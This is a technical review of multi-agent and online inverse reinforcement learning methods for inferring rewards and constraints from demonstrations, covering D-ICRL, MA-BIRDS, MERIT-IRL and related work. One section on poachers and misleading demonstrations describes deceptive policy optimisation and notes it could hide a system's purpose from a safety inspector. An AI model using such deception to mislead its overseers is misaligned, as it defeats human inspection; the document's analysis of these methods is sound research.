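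Scale may account for much of the gap. Liu and Zhu programmed the experts to act optimally, and an observer can't infer the scale of an optimal agent's rewards from its behaviour. If the learned weights were a quarter of the true ones, the distance would be 0.75 but the best policy would still be right. Weights pointing up to 49 degrees away from the true direction could give the same distance, and that could be a serious error. Comparing the directions of the weights would distinguish these cases better than the distance does.

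A reward and a constraint can also explain the same behavior. Liu and colleagues explain that the assumption of linear rewards and costs is meant to address this ambiguity. The assumption lets Liu and Zhu prove that the inner problem has a unique solution for any given cost weights. That solution isn't necessarily the true reward, and it is the best fit only among rewards that the chosen features can express.

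A more basic limit is that the team's behaviour depends only on the sum of the rewards. If both drones are rewarded for keeping their distance from each other, weights of 3 for the first drone and 1 for the second produce the same flights as weights of 2 and 2. Uniqueness fails here because it requires that the experts' features don't duplicate one another. How the weight is divided doesn't matter for predicting this team, but it would if the second drone moved to another team or began to act in its own interest. In the grid world each expert had its own goal, so this ambiguity was probably not the main reason for the large distance.

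### Two drones steered by people

For a second test, Liu and Zhu used the robot simulator Gazebo to build a room with continuous positions, where two drones had to reach diagonally opposite doors without colliding. People steered the drones, so the demonstrations were not necessarily optimal. One learner received four pairs of trajectories and the other five.

Both learners' policies got the drones to their doors without a collision 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a single learner with all nine pairs. The learners found every real constraint, and 2.8 percent of the constraints they inferred were false. The greedy method succeeded 84 percent of the time and missed 13 percent of the constraints, even though Liu and Zhu gave it the reward that D-ICRL had learned. For every method, the success and violation rates add up to 100 percent, so every failure seems to have been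 a violation rather than a drone not reaching its door.

Nine pairs of flights is very little data. The result also depends on the learners starting with suitable features, which here divided the room into cells that could each be forbidden. Nobody knows the true reward of a person steering a drone, so Liu and Zhu couldn't check the reward they inferred.

### What the method requires

The linear features limit which constraints the learners can find. If the real rule is to stay away from people but the cost features only describe fixed cells, the learners will forbid the cells around the desk, and that constraint will be wrong once the person moves. Anwar and colleagues' classifier can represent more complicated constraints, but it requires a known reward.

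D-ICRL also needs the transition probabilities. A company that built the drones may have a good model of how they fly, but an outside observer may not.

The method also requires a lot of communication. In every round of the outer loop, each learner must hear from every other learner, whereas occasional contact is enough in the inner loop. Because the learners may start with different cost weights, the whole group has to solve a separate inner problem for each learner's weights. Four learners therefore solve four inner problems per round, and every inner step requires a new policy. Liu and Zhu list frequent communication as a limitation, and their later algorithm for streaming demonstrations updates both levels only once per round because this double loop would be too slow.

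The guarantees also assume that every learner follows the procedure. Because averaging spreads errors along with information, one learner that has a faulty sensor or deliberately shares false information could shift the constraints that all of them learn.

### The same limits, different goals

An observer can learn more about a constraint from experts with different goals. A drone that never crosses a corner may have no reason to go there, but if ten drones with different destinations all avoid it, including some that could have used it as a shortcut, a ban is much more likely. A single action can hardly provide such evidence, except perhaps when a teammate visibly corrects a plan that would have violated the constraint.

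Liu and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to this problem. Lindner and colleagues don't need to know any of the experts' rewards. They compute the feature expectations of each demonstrated policy and treat any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of these as safe. For instance, if one safe policy spends 1 second near people and 8 near the window, and another spends 3 and 2, then a policy that spends 2 and 5 is safe too, as long as the cost is a weighted sum of these times. But a policy that avoids both people and the window would count as unsafe, because no average of the demonstrations produces it. Kim and colleagues' method is less restrictive. It looks for one constraint that explains the experts' behaviour on all the tasks, but it needs the reward for each task and a class of plausible constraints to search.

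Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer both the goals and the shared constraints from a mixed pile of unlabelled trajectories. Their method, MOCI, assumes $K$ types of expert. (This $K$ has nothing to do with the number of inner steps above.) Each type has its own reward weights $w_k$ and makes up a share $p_k$ of the population, and all of them obey the same set of forbidden states $C$. The probability of a trajectory that breaks no constraint is

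$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,\frac{e^{R_{w_k}(\tau)}}{Z(C,w_k)}.$$

MOCI fits this model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing who produced each trajectory and updating everything else:

1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each type. If the types are equally common and a trajectory has probability 0.02 under one and 0.005 under the other, it belongs to the first with probability 0.8.
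2. Update each type's reward weights by observed minus expected features, counting each trajectory in proportion to those probabilities.
3. Among the states that no expert visited, forbid the one that most increases the likelihood of the whole dataset, and continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

In the main experiment, one type of expert liked walking on grass and the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten trajectories of each type, MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also wrongly marked several ordinary cells that no expert had visited. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, the threshold is the only safeguard against such errors.

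Shah and colleagues then compared MOCI with two single-expert methods on a five-by-five grid. The mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for a greedy method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' classifier. If each cell is either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25.

Another of their experiments suggests that this improvement does not come from separating the two types of expert. They ran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets with $K=2$ and again with $K=1$, which assigns every expert the same reward.

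| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Inferred constraints that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Real constraints that MOCI found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The difference in constraint error is about a tenth of the standard deviation across datasets. Shah and colleagues report that the two-type model made each trajectory about 3 percent more likely, a statistically significant gain. But even with one type, MOCI's error was about the same as in its comparison with the other methods. Most of its advantage over those methods must therefore come from something other than the second type, possibly from fitting the reward to the data instead of taking one as given.

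Separating the types is still useful for learning what each one wants. D-ICRL can't always learn this for each member of a team, but MOCI can learn it for each type because every trajectory comes from one expert acting alone. However, the user has to choose $K$ in advance, and MOCI doesn't model interaction between experts. If the experts shared the grid, MOCI could mistake a cell that was always occupied for one that was forbidden.

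## Learning from complete trajectories as they arrive

D-ICRL needs all of its recordings before it starts. If the two drones fly every day, the learners have to run it again after each flight. Its double loop is slow, and the next flight may well take place before the computation for the last one has finished. Liu and Zhu designed a second algorithm, MA-BIRDS (multi-agent behavior inference from distributed and streaming demonstrations), for this situation. In each round, every learner observes one complete trajectory of the whole team, then updates its rewards and constraints once each.

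### Earlier methods with linear rewards

*First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) introduces DARKO, an algorithm that learns a person's reward function from a camera on their hat. DARKO treats each stretch of activity between two stops as a trajectory and the stopping place as its goal. After each stop, it takes one gradient step, using the observed features minus the expected features, but it must solve the full soft Bellman equation to compute the expected features. The reward is linear, which makes the loss convex, and Rhinehart and Kitani prove that the regret after $t$ trajectories is below $2B\sqrt{2td}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The bound on average regret therefore halves when the number of trajectories quadruples. In two homes, two offices and a laboratory, DARKO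 gave the person's true goal an average probability of 38 to 67 percent, compared with 10 to 23 percent for a uniform guess among the known goals.

Sometimes the learner can see only part of each trajectory. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019), a robot watches part of a hallway that two guards patrol, and must reach a goal without being spotted. The method fills in the hidden parts of each patrol by sampling from the current model of the guards, then refits the reward, starting from the previous weights. It stores only the number of past patrols and their average features. If 20 patrols averaged 3 turns at one end of the hallway and the next patrol has 6, the new average is $(20\times3+6)/21\approx3.14$.

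This method was up to four times faster than a batch version and about equally accurate. Speed mattered because the robot had a time limit. With a full view of the hallway, the robot reached the goal unseen in about 65 percent of runs using this method, while its success rate with the batch version never exceeded 40 percent. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timeouts, which ended more than half of the batch runs when little of the hallway was visible. But only 10 percent of batch runs timed out with a full view, so something else must explain much of the gap in that condition.

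A running average is enough here because the reward is linear. The features of an old patrol are a fixed list of numbers, except for the hidden parts, which depend on the model that filled them in. If the reward is a neural network, the learner needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the old patrol, and that changes whenever the weights change. The learner therefore has to store any trajectory it will reuse. The loss also stops being convex, so the regret guarantee no longer holds.

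### One step on each level

MA-BIRDS allows nonlinear rewards, including neural networks, but keeps the linear costs of D-ICRL. Rewards are now the outer problem and constraints the inner one. Given a reward $r_\theta$, the inner problem is

$$\max_\pi\;H(\pi)+J_{r_\theta}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu_c(\pi)=\hat\mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the vector of expected cost features and $\hat\mu_c$ is its average in the demonstrations of the current round. D-ICRL matched a single total cost, but MA-BIRDS matches every cost feature separately. The multipliers on these conditions are the estimated cost weights $\omega$, and the solution is the soft Bellman policy for the reward $r_\theta-\omega\cdot\phi_c$. (The paper's formula gives $\omega$ the opposite sign. Here a positive weight is a penalty.) The outer problem chooses $\theta$ to make the observed actions as likely as possible.

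A double-loop method would find the ideal cost weights $\omega^*(\theta)$ before each change to the reward. It could then compute the exact gradient of the outer loss $L$, the negative log-likelihood:

$$\nabla L=\nabla_\theta L-M\,\nabla_\omega L.$$

The matrix $M$ measures how the ideal cost weights shift when the reward changes. To compute it, the learner needs second derivatives and must invert a matrix with one row per cost feature. With 1,000 cells that might be forbidden, that matrix would have a million entries. MA-BIRDS drops the term containing $M$. Liu and Zhu prove that the error this causes is at most proportional to $\lVert\omega^*(\theta)-\omega\rVert$, the distance between the current cost weights and the ideal ones. At the ideal weights, the dropped term vanishes, apart from sampling error, for the same reason as in D-ICRL.

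Learner $v$ then makes two updates in round $n$:

$$\theta_v(n+1)=\sum_{v'}W_{vv'}\theta_{v'}(n)+\frac{\beta_n}{l}\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\big[g(\zeta_v(n-i))-\mathbb E_\pi\,g\big],$$

$$\omega_v(n+1)=\sum_{v'}W_{vv'}\omega_{v'}(n)+\frac{\alpha_n}{l}\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\big[\mu_c(\pi)-\hat\mu_c(\zeta_v(n-i))\big].$$

Here $\zeta_v(n)$ is the trajectory that the learner observed in round $n$, $g$ is the discounted sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along a trajectory, $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ are step sizes, and $l$ is the length of a window over recent rounds. The first term in each line is the consensus averaging of D-ICRL. Both updates work when the learners communicate only occasionally.

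Both updates use the same simulated trajectories from the same policy, so each learner computes one policy per round. It computes the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which may itself take many steps. The "single loop" runs over reward and cost weights. The learner needs a simulator to run the policy in but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

The shared policy depends only on $r_\theta-\omega\cdot\phi_c$, so the ambiguity between rewards and constraints returns if the reward network can represent a cost feature. Suppose that time above the person is both a reward feature and a cost feature, and that both weights start at zero. If the step sizes are equal, each weight ends up with half of the penalty, but if the constraint steps are twice as large, the constraint gets two thirds. The split then depends on the algorithm's settings and gives no information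 about the drone.

### A window over recent flights

In the background example, one update on all five flights raised the predicted share of detours from 29 to 51 percent. If the learner instead updates on a single flight with the same step size, a detour raises the prediction to 60 percent and a straight flight lowers it to 19 percent. Averaging over the last $l$ flights reduces these swings. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) describes such a window as an "effective time unit" for volatile losses.

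The window is also part of how Liu and Zhu measure success. Finding the best fixed parameter for a non-convex loss is NP-hard, so they can't hope to keep ordinary regret small. They use *local regret*, which Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, introduced as a substitute:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\lVert\frac1l\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\nabla L(\theta(n),\,n-i)\Big\rVert^2.$$

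A small value means that, in most rounds, no small change to the parameters would have fitted the last $l$ rounds much better. Parameters far from the current ones might still fit much better.

Even a learner with the right weights would have some local regret. In the drone example, the right weights predict detours 80 percent of the time, but each flight either takes the detour or doesn't, so every flight gives a nonzero gradient. The squared gradient averages 0.29 with a window of one flight and 0.029 with a window of ten, because independent fluctuations partly cancel.

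### What the theorem guarantees

The step sizes shrink as $\alpha_n\propto n^{-\eta_1}$ and $\beta_n\propto n^{-\eta_2}$, with both exponents between 1/2 and 1. Liu and Zhu prove that the expected local regret per round is at most

$$O\Big(\frac1{N^{1-\eta_1}}+\frac1{N^{1-\eta_2}}+\frac1N\Big)+\frac{2C_L^2}{l},$$

where $C_L$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient. The first part vanishes as the number of rounds $N$ grows, at a speed that depends heavily on the exponents. If both are 0.6, halving the slowest terms takes about 5.7 times as many rounds. If both are 0.9, it takes 1,024 times as many. Disagreement between the learners behaves the other way round and disappears faster when the exponents are larger.

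The last term, $2C_L^2/l$, does not shrink as the learners run longer unless the window also grows. The squared gradient cannot exceed $C_L^2$, so the guarantee is informative only for windows longer than two rounds. A window of ten rounds reduces this term to a fifth of $C_L^2$, and a window of 100 reduces it to a fiftieth.

Hazan and colleagues get a floor proportional to $1/l^2$ and prove that this is the best possible order when an adversary may choose the losses. In each round, their algorithm takes gradient steps until the average gradient over the window is almost zero. Only one loss enters the window and one leaves it in the next round, so the average gradient grows by at most the order of $1/l$. The algorithm therefore takes on the order of $2Nl+l^2$ steps, or 2,100 for 100 rounds and a window of ten, leaving out constants. MA-BIRDS takes 100 steps on the reward. The difference is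 large because each step in this setting requires computing another policy.

The better floor may matter less than it seems to if the experts' behaviour is steady. An algorithm that fits the last ten flights almost perfectly is partly fitting random variation, since the right weights leave a squared gradient of order $1/l$, as in the drone example. If the experts keep changing their behaviour, a close fit to recent flights is more useful, and a long window does harm because it averages over behaviour they have abandoned.

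For constraints, the guarantee is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[J_c(\pi_n)^2\big]\le O(N^{\eta_2}+1),$$

where $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the true expected cost of a learner's policy in round $n$. The total may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of rounds. With $\eta_2=0.6$, a hundred times as many rounds raise the bound on the total about 16-fold, so the bound on the average falls by 84 percent. Anybody who lets a robot act on the learned policy from the first flight should expect most of the violations early.

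A stronger result holds if the rewards are linear. The average squared difference between the learned policy's return and the experts' return, both measured under the experts' true reward, goes to zero. This still guarantees only performance, and many wrong rewards would satisfy it.

### Patrollers and drones

In the first experiment, two patrollers on a grid try to swap positions without hitting each other or an obstacle. Liu and Zhu programmed them to act optimally. Two evaders watch them and hope to reach a goal of their own without getting caught. The comparison includes four centralised methods, which receive both evaders' demonstrations:

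- MA-BIRDS with one learner.
- Follow the leader, a version of the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues that finds a near-stationary point for all previous losses in every round.
- A double-loop method based on D-ICRL, which solves the inner problem fully before each outer step.
- An online version of Scobee and Sastry's greedy method, with the true reward supplied.

These are the results after 40 demonstrations, with times as multiples of MA-BIRDS's:

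| | Success | False constraints | Missed constraints | Time per round | Time to 50% success | Time to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-BIRDS, two learners | 95.5–96.0% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MA-BIRDS, one learner | 96.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Follow the leader | 97.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Double loop | 98.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Greedy | 0% | 1.9% | 75.3% | 63.6 | over 318 | over 97 |

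The greedy method failed because it can add only one constraint per round, and by the end it hadn't found three quarters of the constraints.

The double loop took 7.5 times as long per round as MA-BIRDS but only 3.7 times as long to reach 50 percent success, so it needed about half as many rounds and learned more from each early demonstration. Whether that is worth the extra time depends on how fast the demonstrations arrive. Suppose a round of MA-BIRDS takes one minute. If a new demonstration arrives every ten minutes, both methods keep up, and the double loop seems the better choice. If one arrives every two minutes, the double loop will have processed only five demonstrations by the time the 20th arrives.

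"Success" here means that the learned policy takes the *patrollers* to their destinations without a collision. Liu and Zhu don't compare the inferred reward with the true one. They also don't report whether an evader who used the model would have got past the patrol, which is what Arora and colleagues measured.

The second experiment reused the simulated room where people steer two drones to diagonally opposite doors, this time with four learners that each saw one demonstration per round. Their policies succeeded in 97.0 to 97.4 percent of runs, compared with 97.5 percent for the double loop and 98.1 percent for follow the leader. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The double loop took 9.7 times as long per round and 6.8 times as long to reach 90 percent success, so it again needed fewer rounds, this time about 30 percent fewer. A gradient-based constraint method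 from Anwar and colleagues' line of work was as fast as MA-BIRDS and succeeded 98.0 percent of the time, but it had to be given the reward. Liu and Zhu couldn't count false and missed constraints in this experiment because positions are continuous.

### Where the wrong constraints come from

The constraint map learned in the patrol experiment contains three false constraints and lacks two real ones. Both kinds of error follow from the update for $\omega$. If the experts never enter a cell, its observed feature is zero, and the penalty on that cell rises each round in proportion to how often the learner's policy enters it.

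The three false constraints are on cells that the patrollers were free to enter but had no reason to. The error arises because the learners modelled optimal patrollers with a soft policy, which gives every action some probability. Under that policy, the patrollers would have entered these cells often, so the learners could only explain their absence by inferring a constraint. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't correct this, since optimal patrollers would stay out of these cells in those too.

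The two missed constraints, like several that D-ICRL missed, forbid cells that the experts would have avoided anyway. The learned policy rarely enters those cells either, so missing the constraints barely changes the penalty.

Liu and Zhu observe that the methods' different errors made little difference to the learned policies, because the affected cells were behind other obstacles or off the patrollers' routes. That is true for copying the patrollers. A false constraint could be much more serious for an evader, who would think the patrollers can't enter that cell and see it as a good place to hide.

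### Poachers and misleading demonstrations

Liu and Zhu warn that the patrollers could be park rangers and the evaders poachers. They suggest that rangers defend themselves by regularly demonstrating misleading behaviour, so that MA-BIRDS learns a wrong model. They don't test this defence or estimate what rangers would give up by using it.

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) develop such a defence in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*. The observers they consider use one of three batch methods, all of which rely on the average features in the recordings. Experts can therefore steer the inference by changing how often they take each action in each state. Kim and colleagues choose these frequencies $x(s,a)$ to maximise the total reward $\sum r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ plus a term that favours misleading frequencies, while requiring the experts to visit the real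 goals often enough. The user sets the strength of the deception with a parameter, and Kim and colleagues prove limits on how much the deception can reduce the reward.

They distinguish three aims for deception. If the rangers are guarding the northern waterhole, *diversionary* deception makes the poachers infer some other goal, no matter which. *Targeted* deception makes them infer a particular wrong goal, such as guarding the southern waterhole. *Equivocal* deception makes the two waterholes look equally likely. In a simulated network defence problem, all three misled the observer while the experts kept at least 98 percent of the reward they could have earned without deception.

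That figure should be checked before it is applied to rangers. How much experts lose by deceiving an observer depends on whether they have other routes that are nearly as good but look different. They can fake a constraint more easily than they can hide one, because hiding it means breaking it, while faking it only means staying out of somewhere they are allowed to go. MA-BIRDS already infers constraints that don't exist, even when the experts aren't trying to deceive. Rangers who always walk round a thicket may persuade poachers that rangers aren't allowed in it, and can then search it whenever they like.

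An observer who keeps updating on a stream of trajectories can recover from a deception. With a window of ten, a misleading patrol makes up a tenth of the observed average for ten rounds and then drops out, and honest patrols gradually undo its effect. This is presumably why the deception has to be regular. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) addresses the easier task of deceiving an observer who sees one trajectory and knows a list of possible rewards. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) shows that if the observer's belief depends only on its previous belief and the expert's latest action, the expert can plan a deception as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states include that belief. It identifies observers that use online inverse reinforcement learning as particularly worth studying. For MA-BIRDS, the belief would have to include every learner's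 weights and all the trajectories in its window, which rangers are unlikely to know.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) finds that inverse reinforcement learning has limitations when demonstrations are deceptive, and calls for more research on that case. Techniques that deceive a poacher can also deceive an honest observer, so a company could use them to hide the purpose of its drones from a safety inspector.

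To use MA-BIRDS currently, a poacher would have to record every ranger's position and action throughout each patrol. Arora and colleagues' method can work with less, but its success rate was low when they tested it on physical robots in a hallway with less than 30 percent of the patrol visible. A poacher also cares most about the patrol under way, and MA-BIRDS can't learn from a patrol until it is over.

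## Learning from a single trajectory before it ends

MERIT-IRL (meta-regularised in-trajectory inverse reinforcement learning), which Liu and Zhu introduced in 2024, learns a reward from a trajectory that is still in progress. For example, it can learn from a drone in mid-flight using the positions and actions seen so far, without any other flights by that drone. It updates its estimate of the reward after every action, whereas MA-BIRDS can update only after a flight ends. MERIT-IRL observes only one expert and treats any other drone as part of the environment.

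Half a flight is very little data, so MERIT-IRL relies on two other sources of information. One is a simulator, which it uses to continue the flight. The other is a *prior*, a starting guess about the reward that it learns from other experts. The loss for the action at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\theta)=-\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac{\lambda\gamma^t}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft Bellman policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The first term is small if that policy makes the observed action likely. The second penalises distance from the prior $\bar\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks both terms as the trajectory goes on, which has large consequences for the guarantees.

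### Completing the trajectory

Other methods can also learn from pieces of trajectories. *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control* (Liang, Jin and Mou, 2020) estimates the weights of an objective from a growing collection of short segments, each from an optimal trajectory. Liu and Zhu also discuss methods that compare what the expert did after a given state with what the learner's policy would do from there. Those methods need the expert's later behavior, which doesn't exist yet while the trajectory is unfolding.

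MERIT-IRL compares full trajectories because comparing only prefixes would ignore the rest of the journey. It runs its current policy from the expert's latest state and action, and attaches this simulated suffix to the observed prefix. It then compares the completed trajectory with a *rollout*, a simulated run of the same policy from the expert's starting state.

This turns out to be the exact gradient of the losses so far. In the background section, the values of intermediate states cancelled and only the value of the first state survived. If the data stop at time $t$, the value of the state that comes next survives too, and its gradient is the expected total of the features from there on. The gradient is therefore

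$$\nabla\sum_{i=0}^{t}L_i(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i\ge0}\gamma^i\nabla r_\theta\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]-\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\nabla r_\theta(s_i,a_i)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i>t}\gamma^i\nabla r_\theta\,\Big|\,s_t,a_t\Big]+\frac{\lambda(1-\gamma^{t+1})}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\bar\theta).$$

The terms are the full rollout, the observed prefix, the simulated suffix and the effect of the prior. The formula is exact if the transitions are deterministic and correct on average if they are random. The suffix measures what the expert's actions so far have made more likely, but adds no evidence about what the expert will do next.

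### Five steps from the goal

Suppose a drone is in a corridor with a possible goal five steps ahead. At each step it either advances or stays, and once it reaches the goal it remains there. The only feature is 1 for each step spent at the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma=0.9$. The learner starts with a weight of zero on this feature, so its policy assigns each action probability 1/2.

A drone that has reached the goal collects a discounted total of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ from then on. Each step of distance from the goal multiplies the expected total by a factor $f$. At each time step, the drone moves one step closer with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays where it is. Both outcomes are discounted by 0.9, so $f=0.45+0.45f$, which gives $f=0.818$. The start is five steps from the goal, so the expected total from there is $10\times0.818^5=3.67$.

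The expert now advances three times. The two ways of updating the reward give different answers:

| | Expert's features | Policy's features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed trajectories | 4.88 | 3.67 | 1.21 |

The goal can't be reached in three steps, so the naive comparison provides no learning signal. In the completed trajectory, the policy takes over at time 3, two steps from the goal, and the expected total is $0.9^3\times10\times0.818^2=4.88$. The goal's weight therefore rises from 0 to 1.21, with a step size of 1 and no prior term. After one policy update, the probability of advancing from the start rises from 50 to 71 percent.

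Each advance raises the completed total by 10 percent and each pause lowers it by 10 percent. So if the expert advances half the time, as the policy predicts, the weight stays the same on average. Three pauses would have reduced the total to 2.67 and made the weight negative.

The learner can't tell from the direction of travel how far the expert intends to go. If the corridor continued and the learner had a second feature for a place eight steps ahead, three advances would raise the expected total of that feature by the same 33 percent. The learner can tell which place the expert is heading for only when the expert stops at the first place or passes it.

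These figures are averages over many rollouts, but MERIT-IRL uses one of each kind per update. In this example, a single pair would move the weight in the wrong direction about 15 percent of the time and leave it unchanged another 9 percent.

### The algorithm

Before the trajectory begins, the learner computes the prior $\bar\theta$ and sets $\theta_0=\bar\theta$. Whenever it observes a new state-action pair $(s_t,a_t)$, it does the following:

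1. It evaluates its current policy $\pi_t$ under the current reward. This gives $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward plus entropy from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$.
2. It changes the policy to $\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. It rolls out $\pi_{t+1}$ twice, once from $s_0$ and once from $(s_t,a_t)$.
4. It attaches the second rollout to the observed prefix and computes the estimated gradient $g_t$, which is the discounted sum of $\nabla r_\theta$ along the first rollout, minus the same sum along the completed trajectory, plus the pull of the prior.
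5. It updates the reward by $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha_t g_t$.

The method uses a single loop because the next action may arrive before the learner can solve a reinforcement learning problem or refit the reward to the whole prefix. The policy lags behind the reward but catches up. If the reward were fixed, each update would shrink the error in $Q$ by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the error would halve in about seven updates. The steps on the reward also get smaller over time, since $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$.

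The analysis assumes that the learner evaluates the policy exactly in the first step. In practice, Liu and Zhu suggest using a single update of a standard algorithm such as soft actor-critic, which trains a network to estimate $Q$. They ran the experiments on a laptop, using a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They don't report how long one update takes.

### A prior from 50 other experts

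One unfinished trajectory isn't enough to determine thousands of network weights. Liu and Zhu therefore learn the prior from a set of related tasks, 50 of them in the robot and stock experiments. These tasks share the new problem's states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but each has an expert with a different reward. The method assumes that the new expert's reward comes from the same distribution as the other experts' rewards.

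Each task $j$ has one trajectory for training and many for evaluation. The learner fits a reward to the training trajectory while staying near the prior, then checks how well that reward explains the other trajectories:

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\;\mathbb E_j\big[L_j^{\text{eval}}(\phi_j)\big],\quad\text{where }\phi_j\text{ minimises}\quad\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\gamma)}\lVert\phi-\bar\theta\rVert^2+L_j^{\text{train}}(\phi).$$

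$L_j^{\text{train}}$ and $L_j^{\text{eval}}$ are the discounted negative log-likelihoods of the training and evaluation trajectories. Starting from a good prior, a single trajectory is therefore enough to find a reward that also explains the expert's other trajectories, even if the prior itself is not a typical expert's reward.

To improve the prior, the learner has to know how a change in $\bar\theta$ would affect the fitted reward $\phi_j$. The gradient is

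$$\Big[I+\frac{1-\gamma}{\lambda}\nabla^2L_j^{\text{train}}(\phi_j)\Big]^{-1}\nabla L_j^{\text{eval}}(\phi_j).$$

If the training trajectory is highly informative about a direction in parameter space, the second derivative there is large and the prior has little effect. For example, if the second derivative is four times $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, the inverse matrix reduces the gradient in that direction to a fifth. In directions where the training trajectory is uninformative, the prior gets the full correction.

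Computing part of the second derivative requires many extra simulations from every visited state, so Liu and Zhu leave that part out. As a result, their convergence bound for the prior contains a constant error that no amount of training removes. If the reward is linear, the parts of the second derivative they keep are all zero, and the method updates the prior with the plain evaluation gradient.

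The prior also limits what the learner can infer later. Liu and Zhu show in their appendix that $\theta_t$ always stays within $2C/\lambda$ of $\bar\theta$, where $C$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. A larger $\lambda$ protects against overfitting, but it also prevents the learner from inferring the parameters of unusual experts, which are far from $\bar\theta$.

### Robots, shares and a shooter

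The first experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper. Each had to hold a target speed $v_{\text{target}}$, and the true reward at each step was $-|v-v_{\text{target}}|$. The experts used to train the prior had targets between 0 and 3, and the ten test experts had targets between 1.5 and 2. The learner saw one 1,000-step trajectory from each test expert.

In the stock market experiment, a simulated investor starts with \$1,000 and trades the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index at their real 2021 prices. The reward is profit minus a penalty for buying stocks whose turbulence, a measure of price fluctuation, is above the investor's personal threshold. The thresholds ranged from 30 to 60 for the prior and from 45 to 50 for the ten test investors.

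Liu and Zhu compared MERIT-IRL with versions that lacked the prior, the completed suffix or both, and with a hindsight method that had the whole trajectory from the start. These are the average returns of the learned policies, under the true reward, once the expert's trajectory had ended:

| | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −182 | −634 | −422 | 403 |
| Hindsight | −209 | −648 | −456 | 390 |
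| MERIT-IRL | −215 | −655 | −477 | 387 |
| Without the prior | −387 | −892 | −670 | 257 |
| With prefix comparison | −548 | −962 | −691 | 192 |
| Prefix comparison, no prior | −765 | −1,349 | −1,112 | 72 |

MERIT-IRL came close to the expert after 40 percent of the trajectory for HalfCheetah, 50 percent for Hopper and 60 percent for Walker, and by trading day 140 of 252 for the stock market. Without the prior, the method needed more than 90 percent of the trajectory for HalfCheetah and about 220 trading days for the stock market.

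The HalfCheetah result suggests that MERIT-IRL learned from the expert as well as from the prior. The test experts came from near the middle of the prior's range of speeds, so a robot that ignored the expert and always ran at 1.5, the midpoint of that range, would miss the test targets by only 0.25 on average. Over 1,000 steps it would lose about 250, even if it reached that speed at once and held it perfectly. MERIT-IRL lost 215. This comparison is uninformative for Walker and Hopper, where the experts themselves lost more than 250.

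The poor results of prefix comparison are harder to explain. Liu and Zhu point out that its gradient is biased because it leaves out everything after time $t$. But the missing part carries a factor of $\gamma^{t+1}$ and shrinks quickly. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would have less than 1 percent of its original weight after 460 steps, and the two methods would make almost the same updates for the rest of the trajectory, which is more than half of it. Perhaps the estimate from prefix comparison was already too far off for its shrinking steps to correct, or the discount factor, which the paper doesn't give for these experiments, was much closer to 1.

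Each time step also adds a new observation and another gradient step on all the old ones, so by step 400 the learner has updated its reward 400 times. Some of the improvement between steps 100 and 400 may therefore come from extra computation on the first 100 actions. Stopping the data at step 100 while continuing the updates would separate the two effects, but Liu and Zhu report no such test.

Liu and Zhu's last experiment simulates the gunman from their opening example, who walks from a door to a target in the opposite corner in 140 steps. A map of the learned reward across the room didn't clearly show the destination at step 40, but it showed the rough area by step 60 and the precise location by step 80, 60 steps before the gunman arrived. The policy learned by step 80 also reached the target in 100 percent of runs. However, the room had only one target, and Liu and Zhu don't test whether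 rescuers would have made better decisions with the inferred reward.

Several older methods that Liu and Zhu cite predict a destination from part of a journey. They learn a reward for each candidate goal from complete trajectories, then use Bayes' rule to pick the goal that best explains the movement so far. Liu and Zhu treat this as a separate problem because these methods don't learn a new reward during the trajectory. They might still be good enough in a building with a known list of rooms, and they would have been a useful baseline.

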